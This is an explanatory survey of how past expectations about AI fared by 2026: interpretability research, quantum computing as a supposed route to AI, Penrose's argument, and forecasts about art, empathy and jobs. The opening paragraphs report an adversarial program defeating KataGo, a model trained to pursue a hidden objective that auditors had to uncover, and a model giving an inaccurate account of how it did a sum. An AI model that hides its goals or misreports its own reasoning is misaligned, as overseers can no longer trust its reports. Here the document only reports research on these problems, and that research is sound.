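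The Go program KataGo had a flaw that nobody found by reading its code and weights, although both were public. By 2022, programs such as KataGo had been far stronger than any human for years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses, which they described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a good amateur player, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15.

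Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. They have made real progress, mostly since 2015. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity in one of its language models, many of which matched recognisable things. One was active when text or a picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. This showed that the pattern helped to cause the model's output and did not just coincide with it.

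The following year another Anthropic team traced some of the steps between a question and a model's answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of patterns roughly estimated the total while another determined that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model's answer was the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. Its developers had not programmed either method. The team said their technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were mostly short.

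A third experiment, also from 2025, tested whether such tools can reveal a hidden aim. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue an unusual objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The result is encouraging, but the successful teams knew there was something to find, and searching the training data helped them a good deal.

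By late 2026 researchers could therefore explain parts of what a leading model did in a particular case, and could sometimes change its behaviour by changing its internals. They could not read its weights and list what it would do in situations nobody had tried. Even clear labels for every unit would not make this possible, because the behaviour depends on how the units act together on each new input. Developers therefore rely mainly on testing a model on many thousands of cases and measuring how often it goes wrong. This gives good estimates for cases similar to those tested. For other cases, developers can predict the model's behaviour only to some extent, as Turing said of a learning machine's teacher.

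## Quantum computing as the expected route to AI, 2013 to 2026

Neural networks learn by moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In 2013 Hartmut Neven, a director of engineering at Google, argued that this method has a weakness that a quantum computer might get around. Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to do some calculations in fewer steps. Some people who followed technology news went further and expected serious AI to depend on such machines. No poll measured how many people held this view, though quantum computing was among the newspaper keywords that Fast and Horvitz linked to AI in those years.

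### Where the expectation came from

The Canadian company D-Wave sold its first quantum machine to the defence company Lockheed Martin in 2011. Google had already been working with D-Wave for some time. In *Machine Learning with Quantum Algorithms*, Neven (2009) described a program trained on a D-Wave chip to spot cars in photographs, which did better than versions his team had trained on ordinary computers. He also wrote that the hardest problems behind machine learning would need server farms too large ever to build.

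On 16 May 2013 Google announced the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab, which NASA would host in California with a D-Wave machine. Neven (2013) wrote in *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* that the goal was to study how quantum computing might advance machine learning. He compared training to finding the lowest point in a landscape of hills and valleys. An ordinary computer walks downhill and may get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest, while a quantum computer has some chance to "tunnel" through the ridge to a lower one. He hoped this would lead to better models for speech recognition, web search and protein folding.

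Neven wrote that quantum computing "may help". On the same day, Suciu (2013) wrote in a technology press article, *Google and NASA Aim to Give AI a Quantum Leap*, that some of the hardest problems, notably in machine learning, "will require quantum computing". Popular Science's *Google and NASA launch quantum artificial intelligence lab* (2013) explained that a quantum computer could produce many analyses of the data at once. In February 2014, *Time* put D-Wave's computer on its cover as "The Infinity Machine". A reader of this coverage could easily have concluded that quantum hardware was the next step for AI, although Google had only announced an experiment.

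Ordinary computers also seemed to be approaching physical limits. Since about 2005, chip makers had not been able to raise clock speeds much without overheating the chips, and transistors would have to stop shrinking once they were a few atoms across. People who thought AI needed far more computing power therefore had a reason to look for a different kind of machine.

### Penrose and the quantum mind

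The hope that quantum hardware would speed up AI is easy to confuse with a much older claim, that a real mind requires quantum physics. The Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known argument for the older claim in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Penrose started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any fixed set of rules that a computer could follow to prove statements about whole numbers. If the rules are strong enough for basic arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement that they cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and so is not just following those rules. Because the same argument applies to every such set of rules, he concluded that human understanding cannot be a computer program. He thought the brain must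 instead use some physical process that no computer can imitate, and looked for it in an undiscovered part of quantum physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

Most critics attack the claim that a mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true. The statement is true only if the rules are free of contradictions, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as a brain's. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Penrose replied that they can correct those mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. The physics is doubtful too. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warm, wet brain would destroy the necessary quantum states within about a ten-trillionth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation, but their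 estimate was also shorter than the roughly one thousandth of a second a nerve cell takes to fire.

Even if Penrose was right, Google's project would not have produced a mind. The quantum computers that Google and others are building can compute only what an ordinary computer could also compute with enough time and memory. By Penrose's argument, they would lack understanding just as a laptop does. Anyone who cited him as a reason to wait for quantum computers misapplied his argument.

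Mathematics was Penrose's main example of something that goes beyond computation, and AI systems on ordinary chips now do original mathematics, including work on quantum computing itself. In November 2026, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) settled a question about the limits of quantum computers that had been open since 2008. An AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026), and a proof-checking program verified it.

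This refutes the popular version of Penrose's argument, that machines cannot do creative mathematics without quantum physics, so that version gets the verdict "failed". It does not refute Penrose himself, who could say that the system proved the theorem without understanding it. It is undecided whether having experiences requires quantum physics, and whether a machine needs experiences to be dangerous is a separate question.

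### What a qubit does

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. A group of qubits has an amplitude for every combination of 0s and 1s, so 50 qubits have more than a million billion amplitudes.

That is the origin of the idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. But a measurement gives only one of the answers, and if all the amplitudes are equal, the result is a random guess. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns at the top of his blog that quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel". His post on the November proof, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), appeared on the same blog.

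Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel out. A quantum algorithm uses this to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers add up. Suppose one of four drawers contains a ball. Two qubits are enough to number the drawers. The search method that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds the ball as follows.

1. Give every drawer an amplitude of 1/2, so that each has a probability of 1/4.
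2. Check the drawers in a way that changes the sign for the one with the ball. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and the probabilities are unchanged.
3. Replace each amplitude with twice the average minus that amplitude. The average is 1/4, so the three empty drawers go to 0 and the drawer with the ball goes to 1.

A measurement now gives the right drawer with certainty after one check, while someone opening the drawers one by one might need three looks to know where the ball is. With more drawers, each round raises the right drawer's amplitude only slightly, and a search through *N* drawers takes about (π/4) × √*N* rounds. For a million drawers, that is about 785 rounds, while a person would need an average of 500,000 looks.

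Grover's quantum speedup is quadratic, meaning that an ordinary computer needs roughly the square of the number of steps a quantum computer needs. Some problems allow much larger speedups. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers into primes that is exponentially faster than any known ordinary method, because it exploits a hidden repeating pattern.

### When fewer steps take longer

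A quantum step is much slower than an ordinary one, partly because qubits are so fragile that the machine has to correct errors constantly. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary computer makes 10¹² checks per second and a quantum computer takes 10⁴ steps per second.

| Items to search | Ordinary checks, at most | Time | Quantum steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 1 second | 785,000 | 79 seconds |
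| 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 hours | 62 million | 1.7 hours |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 11.6 days | 785 million | 22 hours |

At these speeds, the quantum computer is faster only for lists of more than about 6 × 10¹⁵ items. If a thousand ordinary computers split the list, a single quantum computer would break even only at about 6 × 10²¹ items, after running for 71 days.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) did this calculation with realistic speeds for ordinary chips and generous ones for quantum computers. It compared a future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits to a single chip that manufacturers could already make. The quantum computer would do 10,500 low-precision multiplications per second, a graphics chip 195 trillion, and a specialised chip of the same size 550 trillion. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would need about two months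 to catch up with the specialised chip if each check took just one multiplication, and real checks take far more.

They wanted a quantum computer to overtake an ordinary one within about two weeks of running time. A quartic speedup, where the ordinary computer needs the fourth power of the number of quantum steps, would allow 2.8 million multiplications per check in that time. They therefore concluded that quadratic speedups are not enough, and listed many current proposals for training machine-learning models as likely dead ends. They thought chemistry and materials science were the most promising uses, because the speedups there can be exponential and the problems need little data.

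The other obstacle is that machine learning needs a great deal of data. Grover's method requires the quantum computer to be able to check any item on request. If the items are records on an ordinary disk, the machine must first read in all *N* of them, which takes *N* steps. An ordinary computer would have found the right one by then. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their imagined machine would take in data 10,000 times more slowly than the ordinary chip, so a terabyte would take over two hours instead of less than a second. Reading out the result is also slow, because measuring 50 qubits gives only 50 bits and a trained language model has billions of weights.

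Engineers have designed quantum memories that would hold a whole dataset ready for use, but nobody has built one at a useful scale. Without one, a quantum search keeps its speedup only if a short calculation can produce each item, as in password guessing.

### How D-Wave's machines did

D-Wave's machines could not run Grover's method. They are quantum annealers, built for one kind of problem: finding the combination of settings that gives a formula its lowest value. This is like finding the lowest point in Neven's landscape, with the formula's value as height. Most of the press coverage was about annealers, and researchers soon tested whether they were faster than conventional computers.

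*Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits to simulated annealing on a large set of random problems. Simulated annealing is an ordinary program that mostly moves to better solutions but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Counting only computing time, D-Wave's machine was up to ten times faster on some problems and at least a hundred times slower on many others. Across the whole set, the researchers found no evidence that it performed better relative to simulated annealing as problems got bigger. They did not rule out a speedup on other kinds of problem.

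The result contradicted an earlier, more favourable comparison. Rønnow and colleagues attributed the difference to the ordinary software, because the earlier comparison had used generic code on one processor core, while theirs used optimised code on the whole processor. They also described how a false speedup can arise. A machine that spends far longer than it needs on small problems will take hardly any longer on somewhat bigger ones, so its performance will seem to hold up very well as problems get harder.

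Google announced a much more impressive result in December 2015. In *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*, Denchev, Boixo and colleagues (2015) reported that a newer D-Wave machine had solved problems with 945 variables about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on a single processor core. They had designed the problems to have tall, narrow energy barriers, which are easier to tunnel through than to climb over. They stated that the result was not a quantum speedup, because other programs on ordinary computers solved the same problems faster than the D-Wave machine. They expected the next generation of quantum annealers to outperform those programs.

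*Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems* (2016) compared the machine with a wider range of ordinary methods. It found that the tunnelling was real, but that the advantage could disappear on larger problems of the same kind. The figure of 100 million was correct, but it came from a comparison with one program on problems designed to be hard for that program.

### The recommendation algorithm

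Quantum machine learning also had a stronger candidate that did not depend on D-Wave's hardware. Online shops predict what a customer will like from the choices of many others. The data can be laid out as an enormous, mostly empty table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that could pick a good product for a customer without reading the whole table. It was exponentially faster than any method known at the time for ordinary computers. They also dealt with the loading problem by designing a way to store the table that let a quantum computer quickly use any row.

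Ewin Tang set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match a quantum algorithm for recommending products, but found one that did. In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), Tang showed that the quantum algorithm's way of storing the table of customer preferences also helps an ordinary computer. It lets the computer pick entries at random so that large entries, which show strong preferences, come up more often. If customers fall into a small number of types, a modest sample of these entries is enough to work out the types and recommend a product. Much of the quantum algorithm's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with ordinary programs that did not have the data stored this way.

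Tang's algorithm wasn't practical. Its running time grew with the 24th power of one measure of the table's complexity, and it assumed that the shop already knew a large share of everyone's preferences. But it removed the quantum algorithm's exponential advantage, and researchers soon applied the same approach to other quantum algorithms for machine learning. Tang proposed that when a quantum algorithm gets its data in a special form, the ordinary algorithm it is compared with should get the equivalent.

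### What drove AI instead

The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition trained in five or six days on two consumer graphics chips sold for gaming computers. These chips draw games by doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network is similar, because most of it consists of multiplications that don't depend on each other. People who said that ordinary chips were reaching their limits were right about clock speeds, but a calculation that splits into many parts can run faster on more chips without a faster clock.

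The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The 2012 network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By mid-2025 Epoch put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many. Chips improved, but companies also linked far more of them together and ran them for longer, and the internet supplied enough text and pictures to make the larger runs worthwhile. The quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined would need roughly a million billion years to do that much arithmetic, so a quantum method would have to avoid nearly all of it to be practical.

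The valleys Neven described turned out not to matter much. In a landscape with two directions, it's easy to reach a point from which every path leads up, but a network with millions of weights has millions of directions, and at most points at least one of them still leads down. Research from 2014 onwards also suggested that the valleys where large networks end up are mostly about equally good. Developers also don't need the lowest point, because a perfect score on the training examples doesn't guarantee good answers to new ones.

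All three uses that Neven named in 2013 have advanced a great deal on ordinary chips. Deep learning greatly improved speech recognition within a few years and is now used throughout web search. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. No leading AI system in 2026 depends on a quantum computer, so the belief that advanced AI would have to wait for one has failed. The weaker belief that quantum hardware will speed up AI some day had no deadline and remains undecided.

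### The best case for the belief in 2026

The strongest support for the weaker belief comes from *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, by Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, including Neven (2026). Their method reads one piece of data at a time, uses it to rotate the qubits very slightly and then discards it, so it doesn't need a quantum memory. They proved that for some tasks, such as sorting items into two classes, a small quantum computer can do what an ordinary computer could do only with exponentially more memory. The proof covers every possible ordinary method, so nobody can overturn it by finding a better one, which is what Tang did with the recommendation algorithm.

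In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits replaced between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers. But this saves memory, which is cheap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory for the whole dataset takes a comparable number of steps and may well finish first. They compared their method with standard statistical techniques, not with large neural networks, and have not yet run it on a quantum computer.

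Some of the quantum advantage that Tang's approach seemed to remove has also returned. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that, in the worst case, solving a large system of linear equations by the ordinary method takes close to the fourth power of the number of steps the quantum method takes. That speedup is large enough to be useful in practice by the standard of Hoefler and colleagues. But the proof uses specially constructed equations, and the count leaves out the work of loading the data into quantum memory.

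The theorem that Turturean published in November 2026 also limits the belief. It concerns yes-or-no questions about random data, and measures difficulty by how many times a computer has to look at the data. On most such inputs, an ordinary computer needs at most polynomially more looks than a quantum one, so exponential savings require some pattern to exploit. Aaronson stressed that this doesn't affect the quantum speedups for factoring or simulating chemistry. Text and pictures are also full of patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large speedup for AI, but someone would have to find a pattern that only a quantum computer can use.

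The hardware has improved a good deal since 2013. In December 2024 Google showed that spreading one unit of information over more physical qubits could roughly halve its error rate at each step up in size. In July 2026 IBM and its partners reported three calculations that ordinary computers could not check exactly, according to IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. These included a sampling task and a study of quantum phenomena, and are still a long way from everyday usefulness. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses will take between a billion and a trillion operations, while recent sampling experiments have used a few thousand. It lists uses in chemistry, materials, nuclear physics, cryptography and optimisation, but does not list training AI.

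Meanwhile, AI has been speeding up quantum computing. A quantum computer detects errors by measuring extra qubits, and a program then uses those measurements to work out what went wrong. In November 2024 Google introduced AlphaQubit, a neural network that does this. It made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate earlier method and 30% fewer than a faster one, though it was still too slow to keep up with Google's processor. AI also designs programs for quantum computers. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) reported that teams of AI agents had improved on earlier quantum programs by a factor of 290 for arithmetic and 11 for simulations relevant to fusion energy. The agents also supplied computer-checked proofs that the programs work, which matters because no existing computer can test them.

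### What would revive it

The belief would be worth reconsidering if a quantum computer trained a useful model on ordinary data in less time or for less money than the best method on an ordinary computer. The comparison would have to count the time spent loading the data and reading out the result, and the advantage would have to grow with the size of the task. The advantage should also survive a few years of attempts to match it, since Tang's answer to the quantum recommendation algorithm came more than two years later. A successful hardware test of Zhao and colleagues' method would be a first step, particularly on a data stream too large to store.

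To revive Penrose's claim, biologists would have to show that nerve cells use quantum states to process information, and someone would have to find a task that people can do but no ordinary computer ever could. A faster quantum computer would not help with either.

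## Art, conversation and jobs: what machines were expected to take over first

Penrose looked for something no computer could ever do, but most commentators in the early 2010s asked only what computers would be slowest to learn. They usually answered art, empathy and professional judgement. They expected factory work, driving and paperwork to be automated first because these were repetitive. Two Oxford researchers put famous numbers on this ranking, but the public was less sure of it, especially about art.

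### Which jobs looked safe

Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) collected views on the coming decade from 1,896 people whom Pew had invited as technology experts. They chose whether to reply, so their answers don't represent any wider group. Some argued that jobs requiring empathy, creativity, judgement or critical thinking would never be widely automated. Pamela Rutledge, who directed a media psychology centre, wrote that an app could dial your mother's number and even send her flowers, but could not connect with her emotionally. Others thought office work was next. Jerry Michalski expected automation to beat human workers almost everywhere, but his short list of safe work included editing, coaching, gardening and babysitting.

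Journalists passed the ranking on to a wider audience. Future Intelligence's *One third of jobs will go to robots by 2024* (2014) reported that Michael Osborne, one of the Oxford researchers, thought machines would need many decades of development before they could handle creative tasks or tasks requiring empathy. The following April, Sherman's *‘Highly creative’ professionals won’t lose their jobs to robots, study finds* (2015) quoted a list of occupations with "a very high degree of resistance to automation", which began with artists, musicians and computer programmers.

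No known poll of the period asked the public to rank jobs by risk, but workers' fears followed the same pattern. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) reported a Pew survey of 2,001 American adults from June and July 2015. Among manual workers, 17% were at least somewhat concerned that their employer would replace them with machines or software, compared with 5% of other workers. Manual workers worried more about every threat on Pew's list, including bad management and cheaper labour, but this gap was especially wide. The Next Web (2016) attributed the gap to machines having mostly replaced physical work until then, and warned that desk workers could no longer feel comfortable.

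### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The expert version of the ranking comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which argued that computers could already do almost any task for which enough data existed, unless one of three bottlenecks stood in the way. The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room. The second was creative intelligence, the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable. The third was social intelligence, which people need for negotiation, persuasion and care. Frey and Osborne then estimated the risk to each occupation.

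1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the best available equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They picked the occupations they felt surest about. Dishwashers and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons and fashion designers got a 0.
2. They described each occupation with nine numbers from a US government database, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or persuasion the work requires.
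3. A program learned how the labels varied with the nine numbers. It gave each occupation a score *f*, with similar occupations getting similar scores, and converted the score into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −3 gives about 5%.
4. They ran the program on 702 occupations, which covered 138 million American jobs in 2010. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and 47% of employment was in those occupations.

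To test the program, Frey and Osborne trained it on half the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This measures how well the program reproduced the researchers' judgement, not whether that judgement was right. They had labelled waiters as safe, but the program gave waiters a 94% chance of automation because their nine numbers resembled those of occupations labelled 1. Frey and Osborne counted on the program to correct mistaken labels, but in this case their label looks better, since people still serve at most restaurant tables in 2026.

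The 47% figure was the share of employment in occupations that machines could potentially take over in "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs machines would actually take over, which would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, and they left out any new jobs that might appear. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that even occupations that look easy to automate contain tasks that are hard to automate. As LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* describes, they instead assessed the tasks within each job, and they put only about 9% of American jobs at high risk. The 47% claim remains undecided because neither figure predicted actual job losses and two decades from 2013 have not yet passed.

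The reassuring headline about creative professionals came from *Creativity vs. Robots* (Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne, 2015), a report for the British innovation charity Nesta. It used a similar method to sort occupations into creative and non-creative ones, and classed 21% of American jobs as highly creative. It found that 86% of the workers in those jobs faced low or no risk of automation. The UK figure was 87%. The report said this strongly confirmed the intuition that creative jobs were safer. But that result was partly built into the method, because the risk figures came from the 2013 study, which had assumed that creativity was a barrier to automation and used originality and knowledge of fine arts as two of its nine variables.

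### The public was split on art

In February 2014, Pew Research Center asked 1,001 American adults whether, within 50 years, computers would create art as well as humans do. 51% said yes and 45% said no (*U.S. Views of Technology and the Future*, 2014), close to an even split given the margin of error of 3.6 points on each figure. About half the public did not share the experts' confidence that art was safe, though 50 years is a much longer period than Frey and Osborne considered.

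College graduates were more doubtful, with 59% saying it would not happen. They were not pessimistic about technology in general, since people who had attended college were more likely than others to expect laboratories to grow custom organs for transplant. They may have had a higher opinion of art or read more about what machines could not do, but the poll results don't show which.

Pew described the question once as being about art "indistinguishable" from human work and once as being about music, novels, paintings and other important works. Blind tests can check the first version quite well.

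### What happens when people don't know who made it

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) compared readers' judgments of poems by humans and by AI. Readers who were told nothing about the source identified it correctly for 47.3% of the poems, slightly worse than guessing. They thought 61% of the AI poems were by humans, compared with 55% of the human poems. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, with an average of 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human poems.

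That experiment used only ten poems, so a different selection could have changed the ratings. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) drew on a larger set, with 30 poems that a language model wrote after a workshop had shaped its style. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged six poems, half of them by established poets. They thought a human had written the human poems 54% of the time and the AI poems 52% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

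The evidence on pictures is similar. Participants in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* could not reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they preferred the AI images. About 11,000 readers of the blogger Scott Alexander did slightly better in 2024, typically scoring 60% on 50 pictures.

The evidence on music is less clear. For *Melody or Machine* (2025), researchers asked website visitors to listen to two songs and choose the one that sounded more realistic. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and songs from several AI systems rated above human songs. However, recent AI songs were not equally convincing. Songs from the AI service Suno scored 1,014 in the researchers' own collection and 902 in another. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated songs would be expected to win about two out of three comparisons.

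But music that sounds realistic isn't necessarily good. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners who didn't know the source rated human compositions highest for beauty, quality, emotional expression and liking, followed by works made by a human and an AI together, then purely AI works. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used songs that ordinary customers had made with Suno, so the researchers could not pick the most convincing ones. Listeners were better at spotting the AI song when the two songs in a pair were similar, and they mostly cited the voice and technical flaws.

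The belief that computers could not make art that people would mistake for human work has proved wrong, at least for short poems and pictures. On this reading, the 51% who expected such art by 2064 were right, and it arrived decades before then.

### What a blind test leaves out

Even a simple program can fool many readers with a poem. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one from 2015 with poems by Racter, a program from the 1980s that followed hand-written rules. About 65% of readers could not tell whether a human had written its poems. The test had no proper controls, but it suggests that people will assume a strange line in a short poem is intentional. A program writing a novel has many more chances to contradict itself.

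Whether readers prefer AI writing to human writing also depends on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared short passages by trained writers with passages by AI. When the AI had only instructions and examples, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human prose for quality by odds of about eight to one, while 516 general readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained a model further on the complete works of the author it was imitating, the expert readers also preferred the AI's prose. The early gap between experts and other readers is therefore a poor basis for predicting that experts will always be able to tell AI prose from human prose.

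A blind test also doesn't measure everything people value in art. In *Beauty Is Human*, readers rated poems 0.81 points higher on average when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports an experiment in which 119 people judged 28 pictures with randomly assigned labels. They gave lower ratings to pictures labelled as AI work, especially for skill and for how expensive they looked. People may keep paying for human art even if they can't tell it from AI art, much as they pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy.

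These experiments also can't measure whether an AI would have started a new style or whether anyone will still read its poems in fifty years. It is undecided whether AI can produce important art as good as the best human work.

### Why the creativity barrier gave way

Frey and Osborne thought that programs could already produce novel work. They noted that one called AARON had made thousands of drawings, some of them shown in galleries, and that another had composed music in the style of famous composers. They thought the hard part was stating what people value clearly enough to write it into a program. Because values also vary between cultures and change over time, they judged it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the next few decades.

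But Frey and Osborne had not defined an automatable job, either. They supplied 70 judgements and a program found the pattern. The same approach works for taste, so nobody has to explain what makes a poem good. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better and train a model to predict the choice by giving each answer a score. If the first answer scores *d* higher than the second, the model puts the probability that a person will prefer it at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), the formula Frey and Osborne used for jobs. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

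Most of the skill comes from the model's earlier training on human writing. Many image generators learn instead from captioned pictures with random noise added. The network learns to remove the noise, and can then turn pure noise into a picture that fits a new caption.

### Comfort from a machine

People expected empathy to be at least as safe from automation as art. Frey and Osborne pointed out that chatbots had failed to convince the judges of an annual competition that they were human, even in text-only conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then say which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

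Besides passing for human, AI does well at comforting people. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a public internet forum and compared doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. Health professionals who didn't know the source rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short answers in their spare time, so the comparison favors ChatGPT. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages from an AI made recipients feel more heard than messages from other people did, but the effect shrank when recipients learned that an AI had written them, much as people value art less when it is labeled as AI-made.

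The belief that machines could not write words that people find caring was wrong. That doesn't mean machines feel anything or can replace a friend who comes over to help. People still do most of the work in jobs that combine conversation with physical care.

### Everyone else's job

Americans in 2015 were more pessimistic about AI's effect on work than about its effect on society. Monmouth University Polling Institute found that 72% thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, while 19% thought they would help. Even among people who had heard a lot about AI, 55% expected harm.

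People were much calmer about their own jobs. In the survey reported by Smith, 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by humans within 50 years, yet 80% of workers thought their own job would still exist in its current form. Both could be right, because an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it, but it is unlikely that so many workers were in safe jobs. Only 11% of workers were concerned about losing their job to machines or software, fewer than the 26% who worried about bad management.

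People have continued to expect automation to threaten jobs in general more than their own. YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* found that 64% of Britons expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, while 59% of workers thought humans would still mainly do jobs like theirs in 30 years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 poll, found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%. By 2026, white-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs.

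In 2014, Pew canvassed experts on whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes while 52% said no. In 2025, American employers had roughly 19 million more people on their payrolls than in August 2014, and unemployment was below 5%. The many respondents who feared masses of unemployable people by that date were wrong. The narrow majority were right about the outcome, although some of them wrongly expected creativity and problem-solving to remain beyond machines.

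### A British forecast that has come due

The public made one forecast specific enough to check. In March 2016 the British Science Association published a poll in which 60% thought robots or AI programs would lead to fewer jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) names YouGov as the pollster. The ten years ended in March 2026. The published wording doesn't specify a country, so UK employment is the natural test.

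At the start of 2016, the Office for National Statistics counted 31.4 million people in work in the UK, including about 74% of those aged 16 to 64, and the unemployment rate was 5.1%. Ten years later, a little over 34 million people were in work, including about 75% of that age group, and the unemployment rate was again just over 5%. The 2026 figures are less reliable because fewer households now answer the survey, but an error of nearly three million is hardly plausible. The number of people in work rose, so on a plain reading the forecast failed.

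Someone who gave that answer in 2016 could object that the population grew, and that they meant fewer jobs than there would have been without AI. This is a reasonable reading, but it is much harder to test because nobody can observe a Britain without AI. The employment rate gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. It peaked at about 76% just before the pandemic and has since fallen by about one percentage point, which is a little over 400,000 people. If AI had caused the whole fall, it would have eliminated about that many jobs. But much of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and long-term illness accounts for a good part of it.

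AI may have had more effect on hiring. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London told ITPro, in *British public deeply fearful of AI*, that his research on the British labour market also pointed to fewer job openings, fewer entry-level roles and more pressure on white-collar work. But companies were also hiring less because of a weak economy and a rise in employers' payroll taxes in April 2025, so it is unclear whether Britain has fewer jobs than it would have had without AI.

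David Willetts, chair of the British Science Association, was less worried than the people his organisation polled. Business Insider quoted him as saying that the greater problem was that AI could not fill vacant jobs quickly enough. He was right about the next few years, when British employers complained of labour shortages. But in May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* reported that six in ten of the public still thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates.

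### What counts as a job lost to AI

The US job market was also far from collapse in late 2026, though it was weakening. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, lower than the rate of about 5.4% when Monmouth ran its poll in 2015. But hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Unemployment can stay low despite a shortage of openings if few people lose their jobs and those without one stop looking.

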